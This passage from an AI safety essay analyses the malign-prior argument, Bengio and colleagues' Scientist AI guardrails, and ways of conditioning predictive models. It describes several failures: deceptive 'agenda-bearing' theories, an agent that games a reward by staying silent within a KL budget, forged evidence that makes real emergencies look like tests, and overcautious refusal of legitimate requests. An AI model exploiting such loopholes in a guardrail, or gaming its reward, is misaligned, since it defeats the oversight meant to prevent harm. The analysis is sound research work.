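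*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* makes the argument without programs. People ask an oracle, which always makes its honest best prediction, whether their president will later approve of having fought a war with aliens or of having surrendered to the aliens' demands. The oracle reasons that simulations of such an important moment may greatly outnumber the real one. It then concludes that the likely simulators favour the aliens and would show it a satisfied president if it recommended surrender, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

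This is the anthropic capture that Hubinger and colleagues describe, and it blurs the distinction between a theory about deceivers and a theory with an agenda. The oracle's theory is about deceivers, and the oracle has no goal of its own, yet its answer serves the simulators as well as a theory with an agenda would. The post attributes this mostly to the question. The people asked which choice would probably lead to approval, and that question counts simulated and real decisions equally, although the choice matters far more if the war is real.

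### Would simulators succeed?

The most practical objection is that the beings would have to simulate many other worlds, and they might prefer to use that computation for something else. Xu replies that a roughly fixed amount of computation would give them influence over many worlds, so some of them may think it worthwhile.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* goes further, arguing that the beings can't simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, because no program can compute it. They can only simulate people who use an approximation. Useful approximations have to return answers in reasonable time, so they will probably favour fast programs. A program that runs a whole universe, most of it irrelevant to the prediction, is very slow and would get little weight. The beings would therefore have little influence over the approximations people use, although they could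 influence the ideal prior. They might also be too late, because a simulation that contains a copy of their own universe always runs behind the original. By the time it reached the moment when somebody reads their output, that moment would already have passed in their own universe.

A reader replied that influence does not require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of trustworthiness the officials look for without simulating the government. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a similar reason to doubt that a penalty on slow programs would be enough. A theory on which aliens keep Earth in a kind of zoo does not have to simulate the aliens, because it can use abstract reasoning about how likely such a zoo is.

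The Scientist AI's design also penalizes theories that need unnecessary computation. That penalty would very likely rule out a theory containing an alien civilization. It is less clear that the penalty would rule out a compact theory that reasons about which answers would be influential, particularly if the same reasoning helps to predict people.

Other objections concern the simplicity of direct physics and the motives of the simulators. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) reduces the question to whether specifying the other universe's physics takes more bits than specifying our place in our own. Its author, a former sceptic, is unsure of the answer but no longer thinks the argument has an obvious logical flaw. For the argument to work, the other universe must be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly early, since pointing to a very late time may take too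 many bits. Its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care about influencing worlds they can never visit. A program that specified intelligence directly to save time would probably be longer than a direct theory of our world.

Several groups of simulators might also want different things, so their influence could cancel out. Xu answers that 100 equally influential groups could each intervene with 1% probability, so each would sometimes get its way. The groups would have to coordinate without communicating, and the 2025 post expresses doubt that they could reason about one another well enough to do so.

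The post also argues that the simulation theory loses probability over time. If the theory predicts interference at important moments, each important moment without interference is evidence against it. The post's guess is that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The post about the oracle concedes that the problem probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term.

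Limiting a predictor's total error does not guarantee that deceptive theories are kept out. In the discussion under the 2025 post, one reader proposed restricting the prior to programs below a fixed length and running time. Over all the data, the predictor's total error, measured in bits, would then exceed that of any program in the set by at most that program's length. Another reader objected that a deceptive theory could predict accurately until a false prediction would matter. With a limit of 100 bits, for example, the predictor could still give five true statements a probability of about one in a million each, and the limit does not control which five.

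The length penalty in the 2025 paper may still be a good reason to expect few theories with agendas, especially together with the penalty on computation. But Christiano's argument shows that nobody can infer the length penalty from the complexity of the agenda, because a theory can acquire a complicated agenda by running simple instructions. The relevant number is how much longer those instructions are than the best honest theory.

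### The theory prior as a safe base

A quantilizer relies on a base distribution in which harmful options are rare, but how safe that base is depends on how strong the selection from it is. Suppose agenda-bearing theories make up 2⁻³⁰ of a theory prior, or about one part in a billion. Sampling from the best 1% raises their share to at most about one in ten million, while sampling from the best billionth could raise it to 93%.

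People can check how often human demonstrators did something harmful, but they have no such record for a theory prior. The prior ranks theories by length, and a short theory is not necessarily harmless. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues acknowledges that a bad prior can make an honest predictor wrong. It measures safety against the posterior that the Predictor is supposed to approximate, so its guarantee would not cover an agenda-bearing theory with a large share of that posterior. It is a separate question how training might produce a dangerous Predictor even if the posterior is sound.

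A natural proposal lets an AI agent seek reward but requires it to stay close to a predictor of trusted people's behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail when the predictor is Bayesian. Michael Cohen and Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote the 2025 Scientist AI paper.

Part of the problem is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a trusted person never sends a certain email, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the predictor, and so sends the email 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the person. Training makes the predictor give high probability to what people did, but doesn't force it to give zero probability to things they would never do.

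Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. For any theory of how the trusted people behave, there is a second theory that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and then predicts that they will follow a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. The second theory needs Δ more bits, enough to describe the reward, the event, a target level of reward and a small amount of fixed code.

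Before E happens, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The second theory's probability therefore stays at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. Since every theory in the mixture has such a counterpart, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least roughly 2^(−Δ). Switching to the high-reward plan therefore adds about Δ bits to an agent's divergence from the imitator, and continuing to follow the plan adds nothing more, however long it lasts. A limit on total divergence doesn't prevent the switch if it is larger than Δ.

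The proof uses the same length penalty as the 2025 argument but no penalty for poor fit, because the two theories differ only in situations that have not yet occurred. More training data helps only by ensuring that fewer simple events that could serve as E remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

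The theorem has limited bearing on a Scientist AI that only answers questions, because no agent is searching its theories for ones that allow high reward, and seeing E does not make the switched theories more probable. The danger appears when someone selects for the results of the switch, for example by searching the system's predictions for the plan with the highest predicted score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed that fine-tuning with a KL penalty selects in a similar way, because the reward acts as evidence. A score that is hard to reach is then a rare condition that the switched theories predict well.

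### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, and used the unmodified model as both the student and the base. A smaller model scored how positive each student reply sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. The researchers built the agent so that its total divergence from the base over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. They tried budgets of 10 and 20 nats (about 14 and 29 bits).

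With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher led to an empty reply from the student, which the scorer rated as neutral and gave half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost no more. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation, which again used nats roughly only once. With 10 nats, it could only partly establish the silence.

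A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the human writing the model had learned to predict.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the unmodified teacher's higher than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and higher than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average divergence per token, but the agent did not behave more normally. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence, since an agent can use all of it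 on a single change in behavior at the start.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the result does not test the claim that nearly optimal plans have short descriptions. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian mixture. The study used three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and the researchers discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward. The resulting teacher was unhelpful, which is far less serious than the takeover the theorem allows for. Still, the experiment shows that a budget that sounds strict can allow behaviour that people would hardly ever produce.

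### Using the lowest probability

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base rather than replacing the divergence with total variation distance, a common alternative. They prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximize the flawed reward become more likely, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

Their alternative keeps a set of the most probable theories and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the theories' probabilities. If one theory gives an action a probability of 30% and another gives it zero, the cautious imitator gives it zero. These lowest probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

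If the set contains the true theory of the trusted person, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent that stays close to the imitator is therefore at least as close to the person. The less prior weight the true theory had, the more lenient the rule for admitting theories must be to give it at least a 99% chance of being in the set at all times. The set may then need to include more theories, and they may disagree more often.

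The theories will disagree most in unfamiliar situations, so an agent restricted in this way would often stop for help after the kind of event that the switching theories exploit. An earlier result by Cohen and others shows that requests for help become rare over time, but it does not establish how long this takes. There is also no practical way yet to build the cautious imitator, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They hesitate to recommend approximating it with several neural networks where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same plausible theory.

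## Whether the 2026 safety argument and harm guardrails cover rare conditions

A sound posterior offers little protection if training produces a Predictor that departs from it. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that dangerous departures are very unlikely, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as their paper's central result. The argument concerns such departures, but a rare condition can change the posterior itself, so a Predictor might give a dangerous answer without departing from it.

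### What training never rewards

Consequence invariance means that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. For example, if the Predictor's price forecasts moved a market and developers chose between versions by their later forecast errors, they would favour one that pushes prices towards its own forecasts. The 2026 design prevents this by training on a fixed dataset and by not letting the objective, the updates or the choice of which saved version to keep depend on the effects of deployed answers. A later training run's dataset can include what happens after deployment, but only as ordinary records.

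The Predictor may still learn to forecast its own effects. The design treats each released answer as an intervention, a variable set from outside, and sends no training signal back through it.

The paper also gives a formal definition, based on ways of swapping possible futures that leave the past and the prior unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one example, a number moves one step left or right at each turn, and the Predictor's published probability of a right step becomes the true probability, as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. Accuracy alone can't determine what to publish, because any value in that range becomes true once published. A consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images, so any push it gives the number at +3 must be reversed at −3. It therefore can't push the number toward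 +5 from both positions. The paper acknowledges that it could still push the number toward zero, which mirroring leaves in place.

The honest posterior, meaning the exact posterior that the Predictor is trained to approximate, is always consequence-invariant, even when it wrongly favours a forgery or gives most of its weight to an agenda-bearing theory. A test for consequence invariance therefore can't distinguish such a posterior from a good one.

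### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a set limit, the guardrail withholds the answer.

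The paper then defines the residual risk of a Predictor Q as

a(Q) = log-odds of H if Q operates behind its guardrail − log-odds of H if the system never answers

with negative values counted as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds a threshold that the designers choose. Both log-odds in this definition come from the honest posterior, so "dangerous" means dangerous according to the posterior.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

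P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The factors refer to loss bands, which are groups of Predictors with nearly the same training loss. The loss is zero only for a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization, before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. If R_shell were instead one in 1,000, the bound would be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

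The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If each error occurred independently in one Predictor in 100, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Predictors would make all 10,000 errors. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly claims that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

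The chatbot figure depends heavily on the errors being independent, which the paper assumes only for illustration and which is not an assumption of the theorem. One mistaken belief, such as "these users are test accounts", could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million in some loss band had that belief, R_shell would be at least one in a million. Being wrong on so many queries should raise the Predictor's loss and move it into a worse band, but that does not show that such Predictors would be rare in the new band. In an appendix, the paper argues from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces that they would be rare, but acknowledges that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

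C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that favors dangerous Predictors. Any concentration on them would have to come from an accidental link with something training does respond to, such as accuracy or coherence. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from reward-based training, but it doesn't give a value for C_bad.

*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a reason to expect such a link. It argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because consequentialists are more general than collections of heuristics. A commenter objected that developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, rather than starting with an agent and forcing it to predict. That is an accurate description of the procedure, but it leaves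 open what kind of model the procedure finds. If accurate models tended to be consequentialists, training for accuracy could raise C_bad even though it never rewarded the model for the effects of its outputs.

Given its assumptions, the theorem takes only a few lines to prove, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on the two factors, neither of which can be computed directly. The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands, which could refute a claim that R_shell is small but could not confirm it. A weaker result does not require C_bad to be small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail.

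### When the honest posterior favours a deceptive account

The paper considers a posterior that explains its data through a hidden strategic actor, and argues that sustained harm would still require a structured pattern of errors in the guardrail's estimates. This argument works if the Predictor gives a malicious-agent explanation more weight than the honest posterior does, because the extra weight is a deviation that the bound covers.

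In the superconductor table, however, the posterior itself gave AI staging a probability of 60%. A Predictor that reports 60% has made no error, and answers based on that figure need not deviate from the posterior. The bound on training therefore does not protect against a posterior that favors the wrong explanation.

An appendix offers two replies that fit this case better. The first is that people could find the malicious explanation by asking the system how it accounts for the data. The second is that a posterior that attributes the data to a malicious agent should also assign probability to the harm that agent would do, which would make the guardrail more likely to withhold an answer. The second reply works well for the physicist's file, because if an AI probably forged the file so that people would manufacture something dangerous, releasing manufacturing instructions looks risky. It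 is weaker if the posterior includes the forger but doesn't identify which answer the forger wants.

The second reply's conclusion reverses when the deceptive explanation is harmless, as with the tests, tricks and satire that language models have suspected. As the posterior shifts toward one of these explanations, the estimated harm falls.

Neither the 2026 paper nor the earlier guardrail work contains the following example, and its numbers are invented. An AI agent in a hospital proposes to override an alarm during a very unusual emergency. If the emergency is real, the override has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. If somebody staged the emergency to test the agent, it causes none. The guardrail blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of harm, and the posterior gives 90% to a test. The average is

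0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%

and the action passes. The 90% is not an extreme assumption, since the earlier example of an emergency that is much commoner in tests gave about the same figure.

The average is the right estimate if nine in ten of these emergencies are tests. It fails if the posterior overestimates the share of tests, perhaps because the training data contain many published evaluations and few real emergencies. It also fails if someone has made a real situation look staged. LawZero intends the Scientist AI to monitor other AI systems by analysing their actions, responses and history, and those systems could make that history look more or less staged.

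The 2026 guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without a release, which can reduce the effect of suspecting a test. Suppose that blocking the override would leave a 0.1% chance of the same harm in a real emergency and none in a test. The 90% belief in a test then divides both probabilities by ten, and the override still multiplies the odds of harm by about 50, as in a known emergency. But if tests also carry a 0.1% chance of the harm for unrelated reasons, the override raises the average probability from 0.1% to 0.59% and multiplies the odds by only about six. A guardrail set to block a tenfold increase would stop the override in the first case and allow it in the second.

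### Guardrail adequacy and the exclusions

The safety case also assumes guardrail adequacy, which means that the honest posterior, operating behind its own guardrail for the whole deployment, must not raise the log-odds of H by more than the designers' threshold. The paper treats this as a separate assumption because many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large risk.

In the hospital example, the condition can catch risk that accumulates across overrides. If the agent makes 100 such overrides in one emergency, and each independently has a 5% chance of causing harm, harm is 99.4% likely if the emergency is real. If the posterior assigns a 90% probability to the situation being a test, the overall probability of harm is about 10%, although each override passed at 0.5%. A check on the whole sequence could therefore reject overrides that the individual checks allowed.

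But the posterior's estimate of the total can never exceed its probability that the emergency is real. If that probability were 0.1%, the estimate for all 100 overrides would stay below 0.1%, and the sequence could pass while doing almost certain harm in a real emergency. Adequacy adds up the risks as the posterior estimates them, so it can't correct a posterior that wrongly favors a harmless explanation.

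The paper's exclusions leave this gap open, because its theorems do not settle whether the posterior assesses hazards correctly. They also exclude priors or datasets engineered to make the posterior lead to harm, and adversarial queries, including prompt injection. According to the paper, contextualization should help with injected text, since the system would record a forged instruction as something a source wrote. That would stop the system from obeying the instruction, but the text would still be evidence, and a forger can choose evidence that makes a real emergency look like an exercise.

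The Predictor may also be furthest from the posterior on rare queries. Under the paper's accuracy result, large errors become rare across the queries people actually make, but the paper acknowledges that some unusual queries may still receive overconfident answers after any finite amount of training. The safety argument is mostly about harms that need many such errors. LawZero says the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, so it gives little reassurance to someone who asks one unusual question and acts on the answer.

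### Judging by the most alarming plausible theory

In an earlier proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) judge an action by the theory that predicts the most harm among those still plausible, rather than by an average over theories. They compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A vote can miss a danger if the member with the correct theory is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

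Like the cautious imitator, the rule considers only the more probable theories. It ranks them by posterior probability and admits a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any admitted theory gives. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the set at every step, and the guardrail never underestimates the true risk. The proof rests on a limit to how far evidence tends to count against the truth. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

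In the superconductor table, the probability of honest error started at 5% and fell to 0.3% after the file arrived. With δ at 1%, α must be just under 0.05% to protect an explanation with a 5% prior. Honest error is well above that, so it would still count under the rule even though AI staging is 180 times as probable.

A rare condition can defeat the guarantee if the system treats it as data. Suppose the true theory gives an observation a probability of one in a million, and the average over all theories is one in 1,000. The true theory's posterior falls to a thousandth of its prior, and the rule may drop it. If δ is 1%, real observations are this misleading at most 1% of the time, but a user can type such a condition into a hypothetical at any time. The 2024 theorem avoids this by letting only real observations, and not the query's context, change the theories' weights, so the guarantee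 holds for any context. The 2026 Predictor also conditions on the query's context, which can change the weights, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over.

The paper also proves a simpler result for independent observations from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm that theory predicts and uses the theory with the largest product. After enough data, that theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true value, but the result gives no bound on how much data is needed.

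The 2024 paper also considers tampering with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and a rival predicts when the record will show harm. The two agree as long as the recording works, so data from that period doesn't change their relative odds from those in the prior. The example of the diamond and the camera has the same structure. With a small enough α, the set is very likely to contain both theories until the recording first fails. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the action that would cause the first failure. After a failure, the evidence favours the theory about the record.

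### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both versions of the rule on a simulated bandit, a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely and learns from the rewards. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set near the average payout expected from the best arm, so high rewards are dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns.

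| Guardrail | What happened |
|---|---|
| Knows the true pattern | Almost no explosions with a strict harm limit, but many with a limit of 10% per turn |
| Averages over the posterior | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent ones with a looser limit, and usually less reward than the guardrail that knows the pattern |
| Most alarming plausible theory, α near 1 | Rarely blocks an action, so explosions are frequent |
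| Most alarming plausible theory, α near 0 | Blocks almost everything, so there are few explosions and little reward |
| Largest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as α near 0 |

At intermediate values of α, the cautious rule performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. Even the guardrail with access to the truth failed at a 10% limit, because small risks accumulate over turns. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns leads to an explosion 93% of the time.

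Each pattern has a prior of one in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, where the rule blocks nearly everything. At larger values of α, the rule overestimated harm much more often than the theorem promises, but this offers limited reassurance because the overestimates came mostly from safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually produced an underestimate.

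The experiment fairly tests the tradeoff between caution and reward, but it provides little evidence about rare conditions, because the true pattern was always among the candidates, it had the same prior as the others, and nobody staged the rewards.

### Both ways to fail

Suppose the hospital guardrail treats "this is a test" and "this is real" as separate theories. The table applies the 1% harm limit with α = 0.5%.

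| Posterior that the emergency is real | Average harm | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | Blocks | Blocks |
| 10% | 0.5% | Allows | Blocks |
| 1% | 0.05% | Allows | Blocks |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | Allows | Allows |

The cautious rule blocks the override at 10% because the theory that the emergency is real is still plausible and predicts 5% harm. It allows the override in the last row, where the condition is strong enough to remove that theory from the set. The rule based on the largest product would block the override in every row, because the test theory predicts no harm and so its product is always zero.

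These results depend on how the system divides up its uncertainty. Under a single theory, nine in ten such emergencies might be tests. That theory would predict 0.5% harm, and if every admitted theory agreed, the cautious rule would allow the override. The rule guards against being wrong about how the world works, but it doesn't separate the possible situations within a theory. An explanation of one file or emergency could count as a theory or as a situation within one, so designers would have to decide which explanations the guardrail considers separately.

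The cautious rule can also make the system refuse far too much. Suppose the physicist asks how to make a sample of her material, and one theory is that an AI forged the file to get people to make something lethal. This theory's probability starts at one in a billion, and a one-in-a-million condition can raise it to at most one in 1,000. Even if harm is certain under the theory, it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the average, which stays below a 1% limit if the other risks are small. But with α at one in 10,000, the cautious rule admits the theory, so the system refuses the request. The system also becomes more likely to refuse to help her check her evidence as that evidence looks stronger.

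In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem. They note that some simple theories might classify harmless actions as harmful however much data the system has, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. That should work better for routine actions than for making a new material, which no mentor has done. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. A rare condition may be one such loophole, since an agent could lower the average by making its situation look like a test, or trigger a refusal by making it look like a trap.

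The cautious rule trades accuracy for safety by deliberately using a harm estimate above the average. LawZero's claim that there is no trade-off between the two may still be true of training, where the same objective penalizes errors and coordinated deception.

### Whether the true theory is among the candidates

Both guarantees in the 2024 paper assume that the true theory is one of the candidates and has a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* calls the mathematics genuine but argues that there is no approximately correct fallback if this assumption fails, and that nobody can check the assumption independently. To confirm that the candidates include an adequate theory of harm in an open-ended world, people would have to establish much of what the guarantee was meant to provide.

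One small qualification to the last point is that, according to the 2024 paper, the posterior for independent data can concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth when the truth itself is missing. But "closest" refers to predicting the observations. The theory that tracked the harm record instead of real harm, for example, would predict every observation well while being wrong about harm. The critique is therefore right about the harm bound.

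The 2026 paper also assumes that at least one of its causal models is correct. It supports this assumption by allowing models of any length in natural language, mathematics or code, each with a positive prior. This makes it more plausible that a correct model is included, but gives that model a very small prior. A real model of the world would need far more than 30 bits. Even if the shortest correct model took only 30 bits, and each bit halved its prior, a 99% guarantee from the cautious rule would need α below about one in 100 billion. The set would then include extremely improbable theories, many of which might be alarming after a rare condition.

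Other criticism concerns the wider design. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* (2025) found it hard, philosophically, to see how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly answers this by having the AI model its own released predictions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also objects that the Scientist AI stays non-agentic only if nobody builds an agent around it, which no theorem about training can ensure. The 2026 paper requires explicit, audited rules for the code around the Predictor, but leaves the safety of agents built on top of it to later work.

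## Asking about rare outcomes with less risk

Users and designers can reduce the risk that a rare condition favours a wrong explanation by changing what they ask, what evidence they supply and which answers they accept. The 2026 safety theorem and the harm guardrails don't prevent this error.

### Asking for less

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to ask for a less improbable outcome. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring how much each one improves the model's output, and stopping when the output no longer improves. Beyond that point, a rarer condition makes an AI author more probable without producing better work. They therefore advise against asking for a full alignment solution until a model is capable of writing one.

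In the earlier example with a baseline of one in 1,000 and a 1% chance of staging, tightening the condition from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raised the AI's posterior probability from 1% to 9%. If the stricter condition doesn't improve the output, it adds that risk for no benefit.

This stopping rule can fail if scores keep rising because the model has started to predict an AI author. Reviewers who can't check a paper might prefer a deceptive AI's persuasive text to honest human work. A sudden jump in scores late in the list is therefore suspicious, and problems with known answers are a safer measure than reviewers' opinions.

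Milder conditions also help when nobody is being deceptive, since only the extreme threshold favoured the erratic machines in Russo's slot-machine example.

Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can safely produce work close to the best that any group of people could do. They think that asking for work that no conceivable human society could produce practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI author, so developers would need another method for such work.

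A user could also ask the model how best to condition it. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment as a whole, so a human is a more plausible author of an answer to it than of a full alignment solution. But the user still needs some reason to think that the model is predicting a person. The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists, and by then developers would already have spent heavily on the model.

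### Choosing the broadest condition

Specific details help people plan, but they can make a condition needlessly rare. Lucassen and Hubinger recommend the broadest condition that would produce the desired result. If five governments each have an independent 2% chance of funding a research programme, requiring one particular government to fund it makes the condition about five times rarer than accepting any of them. Lucassen's example of the four interventions showed that choosing one at random doesn't avoid this problem.

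This advice conflicts with the suggestion to add observations that rule out fiction, but some details exclude far fewer real papers than others. Requiring that a paper did not appear on 1 April excludes many jokes and hardly any real papers. A requirement that every leading researcher endorse the paper would exclude most correct solutions.

The user needs only the text of a solution, so she need not require that people in the predicted world adopt it. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a plan could be excellent for prediction even if it left nobody able to carry out the solution. By the same reasoning, a policy victory in the predicted world helps her little unless somebody there writes down how to repeat it.

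They also suggest using hindsight to find promising conditions that were not especially unlikely. Suppose a laboratory chose research agenda A over agenda B for accidental reasons, and people learn five years later that B would have worked. They could take a model trained on data from before the choice and condition it on the laboratory choosing B. That condition might have a probability near one half. It would be much less likely if choosing B had required an insight that hardly anyone had at the time.

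How rare a condition someone should accept depends on her alternatives. Lucassen and Hubinger's rule is never to use a condition whose probability without the AI is below

odds of a manipulative AI × odds that the alternative succeeds

If the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 999 and the alternative plan has a 10% chance of success (odds of 1 to 9), the limit is about one in 9,000. At that limit, only 10% of predictions come from worlds without the AI, so using the model is no better than the alternative. If the alternative has a 90% chance of success, the limit rises to about one in 110. The rule assumes that the AI would always stage the condition and that research from a world without it would always work.

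### Adding evidence that is hard to forge

The physicist with the superconductivity file can run her own test by growing pure crystals of the material, as the researchers in Stuttgart did with LK-99, and measuring their resistance. Suppose the material would pass with probability 0.9 if it is a superconductor, since some crystals turn out badly, and with probability 0.01 under any other explanation.

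The table shows two updates to the original posterior for her file. One column adds a pass on this test. The other adds another report that an AI forger could write, with probability 0.9 under either genuine discovery or AI staging and 0.01 under either error or fraud.

| Explanation | File alone | File and her own test | File and another forgeable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine discovery | 33% | 98% | 36% |
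| Honest error | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Human fraud | 7% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| AI-staged evidence | 60% | 2% | 64% |

The extra report removes error and fraud as explanations but leaves the odds between a discovery and an AI forgery unchanged. Her own test multiplies the odds of a discovery against a forgery by 90 if the crystals pass. If they fail, the probability of a discovery drops to about 5% and the probability of an AI forgery rises to 85%.

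The file and a passed test together are about a third as likely as the file alone, which raises the amplification ceiling. The probability of AI staging still falls, because a pass is unlikely under that hypothesis. Adding a condition is therefore worthwhile if it is much more likely under the wanted explanation than under deception.

The share of genuine results stays above 90% as long as results staged by an AI would pass less than about 5% of the time. An AI that had broken into the laboratory's computers might get staged results to pass almost every time, and repeating the measurement on the same computers would not help.

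This remedy works best for a system that receives real measurements, such as a Scientist AI. If a user only writes in a prompt that an independent laboratory confirmed the result, a predictive model has to estimate how likely that statement is under each explanation. A superintelligence that controlled the predicted world could have arranged the confirmation too.

Bengio and colleagues' contextualization would record the physicist's measurement as a fact and the reports in the file as claims by their sources. This distinction helps only if the labels are right. Their framework assumes that every recorded observation is true, so if a forged measurement were labelled as a fact, the system could not treat it as forged. They acknowledge that labels can be wrong and recommend data-quality checks and greater uncertainty where safety is at stake.

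Independent evidence also works only if the model treats its source as independent. Gemini 3 did this with Karpathy's search results, but not in every conversation. We can't tell from these anecdotes how often independent evidence works.

### Describing a different world

A user can also describe a world in which a malign AI is less likely to exist. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a sharp rise in the price of computing, a long slump in AI development or a catastrophic solar flare. They even consider a nuclear war in which enough alignment researchers survive to continue their work. The model must assign the event a reasonably high probability, but the event doesn't have to be desirable, since nobody is going to bring it about.

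Such events reduce the chance that somebody builds a malign AI later, but they do little about one that already exists and could have staged them. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that people would produce some desired research over 20 years. The model assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to a malign AI already existing and one in 100 to a new one appearing during those years, and either AI would stage the research. Given that the research appears, the probability of a malign AI is about 9%.

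Suppose the condition also includes a disaster that has a probability of one in 100 and reduces the chance of a new AI to one in 10,000. If the existing AI would stage the disaster, and the disaster doesn't change people's chance of producing the research, the posterior falls to about 1%. If the disaster has a probability of one in 10,000, the posterior rises to about 50%. The human explanation becomes less probable because it also requires the disaster to happen by chance, while the existing AI remains as probable as before.

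Users could check the probability the model assigns to each disaster before choosing one to condition on. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to work for predictions of the future but think it could be much harder for alternative versions of the present.

Asking only about the past can lower the probability the model assigns to a powerful AI already existing. Developers would train the model only on data from before powerful AI existed and use it to predict nothing later than the present. This could make the model much less useful, because it would lack recent data and couldn't be asked about the future. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing datasets that will still be large enough to train good models years from now.

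Asking a newer model about an older date does not give the same protection. A model trained on data up to 2022 has learned that no nuclear war happened in 2020. If a user conditions it on reports of one, it may infer that the reports are fictional or that a superintelligence manipulated the past.

Another approach accepts an AI author but tries to make it a helpful one. Users could condition on the major laboratories agreeing to build AI by a safer method, or on more cooperation and testing than the real world is likely to have. They could also condition on announcements that a technique produces aligned AI, without describing the technique in detail. The announcements should raise the model's probability that the technique works, unless that probability is zero, in which case they will make error or manipulation more probable. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach is more useful as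 a backstop than as the main protection, because users would need a good idea of which methods are safe.

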